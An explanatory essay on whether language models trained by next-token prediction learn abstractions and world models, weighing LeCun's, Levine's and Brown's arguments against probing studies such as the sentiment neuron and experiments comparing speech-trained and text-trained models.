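# Can a model learn how the world works by predicting words?

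## Next-token prediction, abstraction and world models

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on one. The network acquires most of its knowledge by predicting, trillions of times, what comes next in a passage. Researchers disagree about what a network can learn this way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that people have already done the hard part by putting the world into words, and that a network which predicts those words still lacks a model of the physical world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is a "projection of the world", and that learning to predict it accurately teaches a network about the world that produced it. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes both positions and cites a 2022 survey in which language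 researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The disagreement arises partly because "abstraction" and "world model" each have several meanings. An experiment that settles a claim under one meaning can leave it unresolved under another.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word and that come from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far (the context), the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose instead that there are only five, that the context is "The glass rolled off the table and", and that the network produces these made-up probabilities:

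| Possible next token | Probability | Loss if this token comes next, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| shattered | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| bounced | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| landed | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| stopped | 0.08 | 3.64 |
| floated | 0.02 | 5.64 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually comes next in the training text, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. If the author wrote "shattered", which the network gave a probability of 50%, the loss is 1 bit. If the author wrote "floated", perhaps in a story set on a space station, and the network gave it about 2%, the loss is 5.64 bits. The training procedure then changes the network's internal numbers slightly, so that it would have given the actual token a slightly higher probability in that context. The loss doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true or physically plausible. Even if "bounced"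 makes physical sense, giving it a high probability doesn't lower the loss when the author wrote "shattered".

Next-token prediction also gives the probability of a whole passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the loss on a passage is the total of its token losses. To generate text, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats.

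Nothing in this procedure refers to glass or gravity, but some knowledge of both would lower the loss. A network that gave the same five probabilities after "The rubber ball rolled off the table and" as after the sentence about the glass would do badly on one of them. A network that encoded the difference between brittle and elastic things would do better on both, but so would one that had only learned how often "shattered" appears near "glass". We cannot distinguish these two networks by their loss alone, which is why so much of the evidence comes from looking inside them.

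### One scene at three levels of abstraction

An abstraction is a description that keeps what matters for some purpose and drops the rest. If a camera films the falling glass at a modest 640 by 480 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, each frame consists of 921,600 numbers, and a second of video at 30 frames per second contains about 27.6 million.

An engineer could describe the same moment as a list of objects and their properties. Six numbers give the position and orientation of the glass, six more give its velocity and spin, and a few others give the height of the table, the location of its edge and the hardness of the floor. This list leaves out the reflections on the glass and the grain of the wood, but it is enough to estimate when the glass will hit the floor and how fast.

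Someone who saw a glass fall might write, "The glass rolled off the table and shattered." This sentence leaves out the height and speed of the fall. A reader couldn't work out where the shards went, but would know to put shoes on.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) similarly describes the compact states inside learned world models as capturing structure relevant to a task and discarding irrelevant detail. Which details are irrelevant depends on the task. The height of the table matters a great deal to a robot trying to catch the glass but hardly at all to someone sweeping up. Zhu notes that a compact representation can make learning simpler but may lack information that accurate prediction needs.

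LeCun's argument starts from a difference between video and text. A system that learns from video has to find the glass among the pixels, whereas in text the writer has already picked out the glass, the table and the event. But the writer doesn't state that the glass is no longer on the table, that it can no longer be used for drinking, or that the table is probably fine. A network has to infer such facts to predict the rest of the story well.

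### Two meanings of "world model"

Mitchell notes that "world model" has no agreed definition, and Oh finds that researchers use the term inconsistently. Two meanings matter most for the dispute about language models.

In the weaker sense, a world model is an internal representation of the present state of the world that produced the data. It might represent the glass as lying still on its side, five centimetres from the edge. In the stronger sense, a world model also includes a transition model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Zhu writes this as a probability, p(s′ | s, a), where s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state. A transition model would predict that the glass will fall if someone pushes it ten centimetres towards the edge, but stay where it is if someone stands it upright. A network could represent the position of the glass perfectly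 without having a transition model.

Predicting what usually happens next is also different from predicting what an action would do. A network trained on many hours of dinner parties might predict that a glass near the edge of the table will soon be back in the middle, because guests tend to move it. That is a good forecast, but it doesn't help predict what would happen if nobody touched the glass and the cat jumped up. Zhu argues more generally that models which predict without information about actions average over whatever actions their data contain, which limits their use for planning.

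Mitchell describes a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT that helps to place the intermediate cases, using models of the solar system as examples. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. The next is a map, which can show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show the planets' relative positions at other points in their orbits. Only a simulator that includes gravity can predict what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. Evidence that a language model contains something like a map is therefore not evidence that it contains a simulator.

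A useful definition of a world model has to mention the world behind the text, because mathematical notation alone does not distinguish a model of that world from a model of the text. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model of the usual kind fits the standard formalism for world models: the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. This is correct, but the "world" here is only the text, so the result doesn't show whether the network represents anything the text describes, such as a glass. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) objects more broadly that many tasks satisfy the formal equations without serving the core purpose of a world model.

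### A definition that experiments can test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offer a definition of a world model in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room. A camera turns the room into an image, and the first layers of the robot's control network turn the image into internal numbers. The candidate world model is the robot's place on a floor plan, which is much simpler than the room.

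There are two ways to arrive at that place on the plan. Somebody could measure where the robot is in the room and mark it. Or somebody could take the network's internal numbers and apply a simple function to them. If both routes give the same answer, the internal numbers contain a world model. As a formula:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Here α is the observation process that turns the world into data (the camera), f₁ is the part of the network that encodes the data, and g is the simple function that extracts the simplified state. On the left, φ₁ maps the world directly to the simplified state. The small circles mean "applied after", so on the right-hand side α is applied first, then f₁, then g.

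Researchers call a function such as g a probe. They usually fit it on examples with known answers, then test it on new ones. The probe must be simple, such as a weighted sum of the internal numbers or the value of one artificial neuron. A complicated probe could compute the robot's location from almost any version of the image, so its success would reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues also require φ₁ to be simple, though only in the sense that a person could understand it.

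Li and colleagues look inside the network because behaviour can be misleading. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, and they see little use in saying that it has a model of the game. *Beyond World Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for video, between producing plausible images and tracking states internally. Li and colleagues deliberately cover only the representation of states and leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network can fully meet their definition without having a transition model.

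#### The sentiment neuron

Their worked example comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The three researchers, all at OpenAI, trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network processed each review one byte (roughly one character) at a time, kept a running summary in 4,096 units, and was trained only to predict the next byte. After a month of training, its loss was 1.12 bits per byte, which means it typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 0.46.

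The reviews used for this training were not labelled as favourable or unfavourable, but when Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the model's 4,096 units, they found that one unit closely tracked sentiment. A single cut-off on that unit sorted a set of IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

In Li and colleagues' terms, the world is the reviewers and their feelings, the observation process is the writing and collecting of reviews, and the simplified state is the reviewer's sentiment. The probe g just takes the value of one unit, and a human reader who labels the review provides the direct route φ₁. Some trivial cases also satisfy the formula, so Li and colleagues add conditions for calling a world model learned, emergent and causal.

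A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can extract it directly from the input. Otherwise, the network may only have passed on something already plain in the data. The probe here uses one unit, so the fair comparison is with one byte of the review. No single byte reveals whether somebody liked a film, so the neuron easily meets this standard. A more generous comparison is much closer. Radford and colleagues list a score of 91.87% on the same film reviews for an older classifier built on counts of phrases of up to three words. Much of the sentiment can evidently be detected from short phrases.

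Li and colleagues warn that finding facts about the world inside a network does not show that the network derived them. Co-occurrence statistics, which count how often words appear near one another, already contain a rough linear model of some of these facts, such as which capital goes with which country. One check is to replace the trained layers with a random function, run the same inputs through it, and fit a new probe to the output. If that probe does equally well, the original probe's success can't be attributed to training.

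*Emergent* means that no simple function can extract the world model from the output either. Finding a representation of sentiment in the Amazon network is surprising because the network outputs only probabilities for the next byte, whereas a network trained to label sentiment would have to represent it. Other authors use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, a meaning Li and colleagues explicitly set aside.

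The *causal* condition is that the model uses the representation. A model has thousands of internal numbers, so some weighted sum of them is likely to match some simple fact about the world, even if the later layers never use it. Researchers therefore follow a successful probe with an intervention, in which they change the internal representation and check whether the output changes as expected. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit at 1 or at −1 while the network wrote new reviews. It produced praise at 1, including "Best hammock ever!", and complaints at −1, though with some favourable sentences mixed in. They suggest that the training data may explain the favourable sentences, since it had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. Li and colleagues consider the unit a causal but incomplete world model, because it affects the tone of the text without determining each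 next character.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much depends on this one unit by retraining the sentiment classifier without it. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on the IMDB reviews and rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on a set of short film-review sentences. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron on its own. Radford and colleagues had suggested that almost all of the network's information about sentiment was in one unit, which now looks wrong. The intervention result still holds, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from a classifier, not from the network while it was writing, and a unit can steer the output even if many others carry the same information.

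In a more direct test of what the network represents, Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short test sentence. The accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, about chance. Accuracy on long reviews held up with one added word but not with ten. A human reader would not change their mind about a reviewer's opinion so easily. The content of this world model is probably better described as the tone of the recent text than as "the writer's state of mind", the description Li and colleagues give.

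This kind of mixed result is common. Li and colleagues expect the formula to hold only approximately in practice, and they expect networks to combine a partial world model with rules of thumb. They also speculate that a general-purpose language model will at best have local world models, each of which works for only some subjects. Much of the later evidence also comes from probes and interventions, for example on Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello.

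### Text-only models and current frontier systems

The Amazon network was trained only on written text, while the leading systems of late 2026 are also trained on other kinds of data. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the training data included more than 10 trillion text tokens, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. Some of the audio and video was included as text, in the form of transcripts, captions or other descriptions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text, code, images, audio and video as training data for a slightly older system.

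These systems also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers or actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a review of training data that covers computer-use environments, where a model operates software. This kind of training can show a model the results of its own actions, while ordinary prose gives it only second-hand accounts of what actions do. Zhu points out that next-token prediction on a record of observations and actions includes predicting the result of each action. In a computer-use environment, those results involve windows and files rather than physical events such as a glass falling.

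So findings about text-only models do not automatically apply to frontier systems, or the reverse. A frontier system that has also trained on a billion images may pass a test about physical objects that a text-only model fails. Its success would not show that text was enough, since the knowledge may have come from the images or from reinforcement learning. Text-only models therefore give the cleanest evidence on what predicting words can teach, even though they are smaller and older than the systems people now use.

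LeCun's argument combines three claims that need separate tests. They concern whether language models avoid having to learn abstractions because writers have already done so, whether the models represent the physical states that their text describes, and whether they can predict how an action will change those states.

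## The argument that text is abstract before training begins

LeCun had spent at least ten years trying to get neural networks to learn how the world works by predicting video when a simple form of prediction turned out to work remarkably well on text. He told James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that he had long promoted learning by prediction but hadn't expected language to be its main success. He uses his argument about abstraction to explain, in hindsight, why text was easier, and why he thinks the success won't extend to the physical world.

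LeCun doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs four:

1. Text consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so a network can give every possible next token a probability.
2. Writers have already left out much of the detail that nobody could predict.
3. Video has neither advantage, so a system that learns from video must first learn an abstract representation and make its predictions there.
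4. Text contains too little information about the physical world, and too little redundancy, for a network to learn from it how actions change physical states.

The first three are meant to explain why a language model can predict words directly, and the fourth to show that doing so gives it no model of the physical world.

LeCun's emphasis varies from one talk to another. On his slides for a March 2024 lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI*, he gave only the first premise, writing that generative prediction, in which a network predicts the data itself, "only works for text and other discrete modalities". In an interview the same month with the podcaster Lex Fridman, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he added the second, that language is "already to some level abstract" and has already lost a lot of unpredictable information. At a World Economic Forum session, he gave discreteness as the whole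 reason language is simple.

The fourth premise matters to him because of the machine he wants to build. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system that predicts the outcomes of possible action sequences and searches for the one that best meets its goal. He explained at ETH Zurich in *World Models* (2026) that this works only if the system has a world model in the stronger sense, which includes a transition model.

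### One token against one video frame

A network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has to produce 50,000 probabilities after any context, which is easy for a computer. The small video frame described earlier consists of 921,600 colour values. If each value can take 256 levels, there are 256^921,600 possible frames, a number with more than 2.2 million digits. No computer could store a probability for each. LeCun told Manyika that producing a probability distribution over all possible frames is "mathematically intractable".

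This comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets a single token against a whole frame. Like possible frames, possible passages of text are far too numerous to list. There are about 10^4,699 passages of 1,000 tokens. A language model avoids listing them by predicting one token at a time and multiplying the probabilities. The same method works for a digital frame. A network could predict the first colour value from 256 options, then the second given the first, and so on for all 921,600 values. Each step would need far fewer probabilities than predicting a token does.

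Digital video is discrete, like text, and a network can represent a distribution over frames, though slowly. LeCun put it more carefully to Fridman, saying that nobody knows how to represent distributions over continuous, high-dimensional data "in ways that are useful". Whether a distribution is useful depends on what the frames contain as well as how many are possible.

DNA and proteins help separate the first two premises. LeCun told the World Economic Forum audience that generative methods have been very successful on both because, like language, they are made of discrete units. But no writer chose the letters of a genome to record what matters and leave out the rest. If prediction works well on DNA and proteins, discreteness helps even when nobody has abstracted the data.

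### What writers leave out

LeCun's examples of unpredictable detail are mostly visual. He told Fridman that if a camera pans across a room, a system might predict a wall and a light, but not the texture of the carpet. In *AI for the Real World*, a conversation with the investor Annelies Gamble, he used the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall if you let go, but not exactly which way, let alone the value of every pixel in the next frame.

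Suppose the pen can fall in eight equally likely directions, and camera noise randomly sets the last binary digit of every colour value. The noise adds 921,600 bits of loss per frame, whatever the network has learned. Failing to predict the direction adds 3 bits. A network that learned to work out the direction from the pen's initial tilt would therefore reduce its loss by about 0.0003%. The sentence "The pen fell to the left" contains no camera noise, so the direction is a large share of what a model has to predict.

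A network can still learn despite the noise. The noise adds the same amount to every network's loss, so a network that models how pens behave does slightly better than one that doesn't. But a network of limited size can lower its loss much more by modelling shadows and textures.

LeCun's account of failed video models suggests that this second premise matters more than the first. He told Manyika that many researchers had tried to "tokenize the world" by cutting video frames into small squares, turning each square into a vector like the one that stands for a word, and training a large model to predict the next few frames. In his view, this doesn't work very well because the squares still contain all the detail, even when the network receives them in the same form as text.

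LeCun compares the missing step, abstraction, to what scientists do. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, amount and temperature, and leaves out the position and speed of every molecule. JEPA, his alternative to generative prediction, is supposed to learn such reduced descriptions from data. Someone who writes that a pen fell to the left has already reduced the event to such a description.

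Writers remove most of the unpredictable detail, but plenty remains in text. No network can know which name a novelist will give a character, or which of three synonyms a journalist will choose. But because the vocabulary is finite, the network can handle this uncertainty by spreading its probability over the likely names and synonyms.

### From abstract words to a missing world model

Even if the first three premises are true, language models could still have a model of the physical world. A floor plan is far more abstract than a room, yet a robot can navigate by it. Text might likewise leave out details such as the texture of the carpet but keep the facts that matter for predicting what objects do. LeCun needs the fourth premise to rule this out.

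He gave Fridman two reasons for it. Language is "low bandwidth", so it doesn't carry enough information, and people do much of their physical thinking without words. If you imagine rotating a water bottle 90 degrees, or plan something to build out of wood, you manipulate a mental picture of the object, and you may never write down what you know about it. He thinks intelligence requires grounding in some environment, though the environment could be simulated rather than physical.

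LeCun has made this claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In the same interview, he accepted that a language model could plan a trip from New York to Paris if its training had covered similar plans, but only down to the level of detail that people put into words. He said it couldn't use words to work out how to stand up from a chair. In this weaker form, the claim is that a language model knows the part of the physical world that people describe and lacks the rest. Two years later, he told an audience at Brown University that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026). A text-only model that reliably predicted whether a described stack of boxes would topple would refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one.

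By 2026 he had also made an exception for code and mathematics. He told Gamble, whose investment firm backs his new company AMI Labs, that language models work so well in these fields because manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning" there. This fits the rest of his argument. A model that reads a whole proof has everything it needs to check the next step, because the proof is made of symbols, whereas a sentence about a falling glass leaves out almost everything about the fall.

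This exception is a retreat from LeCun's earlier position, though. His 2024 Harvard slides listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models are not good for. In September 2026, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he told a computer-vision conference that AI can write code, do mathematics and win mathematical olympiads, but that training on text alone won't produce human-level intelligence, however high the scores in maths and programming. Mathematical results therefore no longer count against his position, although they would have in 2024.

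The exception also conflicts with his claim to Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. A model does this when it changes one line of a program and predicts what the program will then print. The claim is only plausible if it is limited to physical actions, or to actions whose results the text doesn't fully determine.

### Compression and redundancy

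Fridman objected that language is highly compressed, so a byte of text may contain much more knowledge than a byte of video, and all the text together may contain enough to build a model of the physical world. LeCun conceded that language is compressed and "might represent more information really", but he said that compression also makes it less redundant, and that learning by prediction works less well on less redundant data.

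Data is redundant if some parts of it help to predict others. If you cover part of a table's edge in a video frame, the visible parts show where the edge must run. If you cover a glass in one frame, the frames before and after show roughly where it was. A network that fills in millions of such gaps can learn that edges continue and that objects persist. A perfectly compressed file has no redundancy, because the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before. If a physics textbook were compressed this way, no network could predict the next bit better than chance, so it would learn no physics from trying.

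Ordinary text is a long way from that extreme. The network that OpenAI trained on Amazon reviews reached a loss of 1.12 bits per byte, while a byte can hold 8. Much of the redundancy it exploited was in spelling and grammar, which reveal little about physics. But text also repeats facts about the world. For example, many thousands of writers have mentioned that glass breaks. In the ETH talk, LeCun defended his comparison between the bytes a child sees and the bytes a model reads by saying that the redundancy of video is "a feature, not a bug". He added that too much redundancy is also bad, but he gave no measure of the right amount, so we can't use his argument to judge whether text has enough.

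A more serious problem is that writers also leave out what every reader already knows, such as the fact that a glass falls when it rolls off a table. Such facts are the core of intuitive physics. The brevity that makes text easy to predict may therefore also make it a poor source for learning them. Researchers at Meta and New York University call text a lossy compression of reality in *Beyond Language Modeling*, according to The Decoder. Still, a network may recover a fact that one writer omits by reading another who mentions it.

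### Levine's Plato's Cave

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, reached a similar view from the failure of video models. He published an essay called *Language Models in Plato's Cave* in his newsletter, *Learning and Control*, in June 2025. The title refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of things on a cave wall.

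Levine's explanation for the abilities of language models is that they acquire them by "observing the human mind and copying its function". People learned to represent the world through experience, and then wrote down what they thought. A network that predicts their writing can copy some of those representations without having to discover how people learned them. A network that predicts video has no such representations to copy, which would explain why video models have so far achieved less. Levine offers this as an alternative to the idea that the mind may learn by a procedure as simple as the one used to train language models. Many people find that idea natural because the models end up with abilities that resemble those of the mind, and scientists tend to prefer simple theories that explain a lot.

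LeCun stresses that text leaves out detail nobody could predict, while Levine stresses that it leaves out detail people don't care about. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine imagined pointing a camera out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A network could make real progress by modeling only the physics of water droplets in the clouds, and never model the pedestrians. Text, he said, has already been reduced to "those bits that we as humans care about".

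Because of this difference, LeCun and Levine favor different remedies. LeCun wants a network to keep whatever is predictable. Levine thinks a robot's goal can help it select what to learn, just as someone who is told to learn tennis before a year of watching sport will get more from that year than someone who is told afterwards.

Levine also has a higher opinion than LeCun of what language models know about the physical world. He told Patel that they can reasonably guess what will happen to someone who walks over a floor with a "slippery" sign, and that about five years earlier nobody knew how to give machines this kind of common sense. His company built its robot-control model by adding a movement module to an open Google model trained on text and images. He also describes copying as more than repetition. For example, a language model can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet,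 although dictionaries use that alphabet almost only for single words.

Levine accepts much the same explanation of why text is easier than video, but does not conclude that language models are helpless in the physical world. A network that imitates people's predictions about glasses may have memorised phrases or may represent the glass, and the copying account does not establish which.

### Adam Brown's reply

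LeCun debated these questions with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, at *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*, an event presented by the arts and science centre Pioneer Works. According to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*, when they were asked whether language models understand, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of".

Brown's most general argument was that a simple training objective doesn't limit what training can produce. The Decoder reports him saying that evolution selects for little more than having offspring, yet it produced brains, and that the pressure to reduce prediction error might also produce complex abilities at sufficient scale. This answers the objection that next-token prediction is too simple to produce intelligence. It is a weaker answer to LeCun, who objects to the data, because evolution tested organisms against the physical world, while a text-only model is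 tested only against what people wrote.

Brown also argued that predicting the next token at scale requires understanding the universe, according to the notes in Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*. This does bear on the fourth premise, since it implies that a network would have to learn about the world behind the text to predict it well enough. But the argument only applies to physical facts that affect the text. A network doesn't need to know where the shards of a broken glass went unless writers mention that, or something that depends on it.

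Brown's evidence came largely from mathematics. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's system outscored all but about the top dozen human contestants on problems that were new to it. Brown also cited research that traces calculations inside language models and finds circuits, groups of connected internal units, that do mathematics and that nobody programmed. These results are strong evidence against the claims about mathematics and reasoning on LeCun's 2024 slides, but much weaker evidence against his 2026 position, which exempts mathematics. The circuits still show that next-token prediction can produce a working method as well as stored answers, and researchers can look for similar mechanisms behind physical predictions.

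LeCun complained that language models need far more data than a child, and Brown replied that speed of learning isn't what matters. According to TeamDay, he noted that a cat learns to walk in a week while a human takes a year, and that chess programs play far more games than any grandmaster but end up stronger. This is a good answer to the charge of inefficiency, but it works less well if text lacks the relevant information altogether, because reading more text wouldn't supply it.

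### What would count as evidence

Each premise could be wrong without the others being wrong, so they need different tests.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A finite vocabulary makes prediction workable | Prediction works on discrete data that nobody wrote, such as DNA, and improves when researchers convert continuous data into discrete units | Networks learn equally well from continuous targets with similar content |
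| Writers have removed unpredictable detail | With the same amount of data and computing power, networks learn less about meaning from recorded speech than from its transcript | Networks learn as much from the speech, or catch up with modest extra training |
| Video requires a learned abstraction | Networks that predict learned features represent objects and events better than similar networks that predict pixels | Pixel-predicting networks do as well once they are large enough |
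| Text is too poor a source for a physical world model | Text-only models keep failing to predict the effects of actions in unfamiliar situations, even as they grow | Text-only models succeed at this, and interventions show that they use an internal representation of the physical state |

LeCun's test is more concrete but harder to interpret. He said in the debate that a language model will never clear a dinner table and load a dishwasher, according to Thoughtful Technologist. Levine says his company's robots can already go into an unfamiliar home and try to clean the kitchen. If such a robot learned to load a dishwasher, LeCun could credit its cameras and its practice with real objects, while others could credit the language model inside it. A more informative test would train two otherwise identical robots, one starting from a text-only model and the other from scratch, and measure how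 much sooner the first learned to handle the plates.

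## Language models given less abstract or more abstract units to predict

A recording of someone reading "The glass rolled off the table and shattered" contains the same words as the written sentence, plus the reader's voice, pace and intonation. If text is easy to learn from because writers have left out unpredictable detail, a network should learn less from the recording than from the written sentence. Text should also have little such detail left to remove, so training a network to predict something more abstract than tokens shouldn't help much. Experiments clearly support the prediction about recordings, but only partly support the one about more abstract units.

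Recorded speech is a mild test, though. It brings back detail about the reader, but none about the room in which the glass fell.

### The same audiobooks as text, phones and speech units

Sound is continuous, so researchers usually convert it into units from a fixed vocabulary before they train a language model on it. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. A network that has learned from unlabelled recordings turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts many such lists into, for example, 2,048 groups, and each new slice then receives the number of the group whose centre is nearest. Some units preserve the sound well enough to play it back and can use up to 24,000 bits per second. Others, which speech researchers call semantic tokens, mostly capture pronunciation and use far fewer bits.

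In *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated what makes speech hard to learn from. They trained six language models from scratch, each with 1.1 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and each on a different version of about 50,000 hours of transcribed English audiobooks. Two versions were text, split into word pieces or single letters. Two were phones, the individual sounds of speech ("glass" has four), either grouped into word-sized pieces or kept separate. The fifth repeated each phone for as long as the reader held it, at 50 units per second. The sixth used semantic tokens, which are speech units derived from the sound itself.

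Wang and colleagues then gave each model pairs of items and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. One test paired a real word with an invented one, another paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the last paired a plausible ending to a short story with an implausible one. Random guessing would score 50% on each test.

| Version of the audiobooks | Units per second | Real words (%) | Grammar (%) | Story endings (%) |
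|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in word pieces | 4.45 | 85.1 | 74.9 | 73.6 |
| Text in single letters | 14.53 | 85.6 | 73.3 | 66.0 |
| Phones in word-sized pieces | 4.04 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 70.9 |
| Single phones | 9.97 | 85.8 | 74.5 | 66.6 |
| Phones repeated for their duration | 50 | 85.5 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| Speech units | 50 | 50.8 | 57.3 | 52.9 |

Replacing single letters with single phones doesn't lower the model's scores, so it hardly matters whether the symbols record spelling or pronunciation. With word-sized pieces, the same change lowers the score on story endings by 2.7 points. Repeating each phone to match how long it is spoken lowers the scores on grammar and story endings by 8.3 points each. If a reader takes 0.4 seconds to say "glass", its four phones become 20 units, and the model has to predict how long the reader will hold each sound. Real speech units also vary with the reader's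 voice and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). Switching to them lowers scores by a further 8.9 points on grammar, 5.4 on story endings and 34.7 on recognising words.

Duration therefore accounts for about 48% of the total loss between single phones and speech units on grammar, 61% on story endings and 1% on words. Voice and prosody account for the rest, if Wang and colleagues have labelled the steps correctly. The share for story endings understates the harm from voice and prosody, because the model was only 8.3 points above chance before the switch to speech units. It lost about two-thirds of that margin.

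But voice and prosody probably don't explain everything that went wrong in the last step. The phones came from software that aligns a recording with its transcript, so a given word nearly always has the same phones, whoever reads it. The speech units came from the sound alone, and the same word can appear as many different sequences. Some of that variation reflects the reader's voice, but some may come from poor clustering. The score of 50.8% on words, barely above chance, suggests the units were poor. A speech model from 2021 with a tenth as many parameters scored 64.8% on a version of the same test, according to a comparison in *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026).

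Discreteness cannot explain why text did so much better, because the speech units and the word pieces both came from vocabularies of 2,048. A choice among 2,048 options carries at most 11 bits, so each second of reading gives the text model up to 49 bits to predict and the speech model up to 550. The words are the same, so the extra bits can only contain timing, voice and noise. This fits LeCun's premise that writers help by leaving out unpredictable detail, but it counts against the version of his argument that he gave at the World Economic Forum, in which discreteness was the whole explanation.

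### How much more training speech needs

Speech models might simply need to be bigger. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 of them, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, and compared them with Pythia, a public family of text models. In both groups, test scores rose as a power of the computing power used in training:

score ∝ C^γ

Here C is the amount of computation, and γ is an exponent that Cuervo and Marxer estimated for each test. On grammar, γ is 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. Ten times as much computation multiplies the text score by 10^0.066, or about 1.16, and the speech score by 10^0.021, or about 1.05. A score of 60% would rise to about 70% with text and 63% with speech. A speech model would need about 1,400 times as much computation, or 10^(0.066/0.021), to improve as much as a text model does with ten times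 as much. Cuervo and Marxer therefore write that speech models improve up to three orders of magnitude more slowly.

| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Gain from 10 times the computation, text | Gain from 10 times the computation, speech | Growth in computation that speech needs to match the text gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 16% | 5% | about 1,400 times |
| Staying on topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | 9% | 6% | about 36 times |
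| Sensible story endings | 0.046 | 0.017 | 11% | 4% | about 500 times |

The factor of 1,400 applies to each tenfold increase for text models. After two such increases, speech models would need an increase of nearly 2 million times to improve as much. Nobody has trained speech models over such a range, and Cuervo and Marxer warn that their extrapolations are optimistic because scores level off as they approach their ceiling.

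Part of the problem is that speech sequences are long. The models could take in only about a dozen spoken sentences at a time, while the plot of an audiobook runs over many pages. When Cuervo and Marxer trained models on synthetic recordings of short, simple stories instead, models of every size did better on story endings. They also tried shortening the sequences by merging frequent runs of speech units into longer ones. This cut the data from 10.9 billion to 6.3 billion tokens, but the resulting models did worse, and Cuervo and Marxer had no explanation. Wang's models, however, improved on story endings when the researchers merged phones. The difference may be that a frequent run of phones is often a word, because a word's phones are consistent, while speech units vary so much from reader to reader that a frequent run of them may not correspond to anything in the language.

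Most developers have avoided the problem by using text. According to *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (2025), practically all modern speech models trained on millions of hours of audio start from a text model or include text in training. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) modeled speech without discrete units, using diffusion, in which a network learns to turn random noise into data step by step. The models got predictably better at language with scale, but the paper concludes that scaling further is impractical without a new representation of speech, a new method, or added text.

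*GSLM2* (November 2026) uses a much better representation. Higuchi and colleagues, most of them at Meta, first trained an encoder on 960 hours of recordings without transcripts. One copy of the encoder receives the whole recording, and a second copy receives it with parts masked and learns to predict what the first computes for those parts. LeCun favours this approach, called feature prediction, for images and video. The researchers then took units from six layers of the encoder. Units from the shallower layers worked best for words and grammar, and units from the deeper layers worked best for stories. A language model predicts all six units together and skips any slice of sound in which none of them changes, which removes much of the information about duration.

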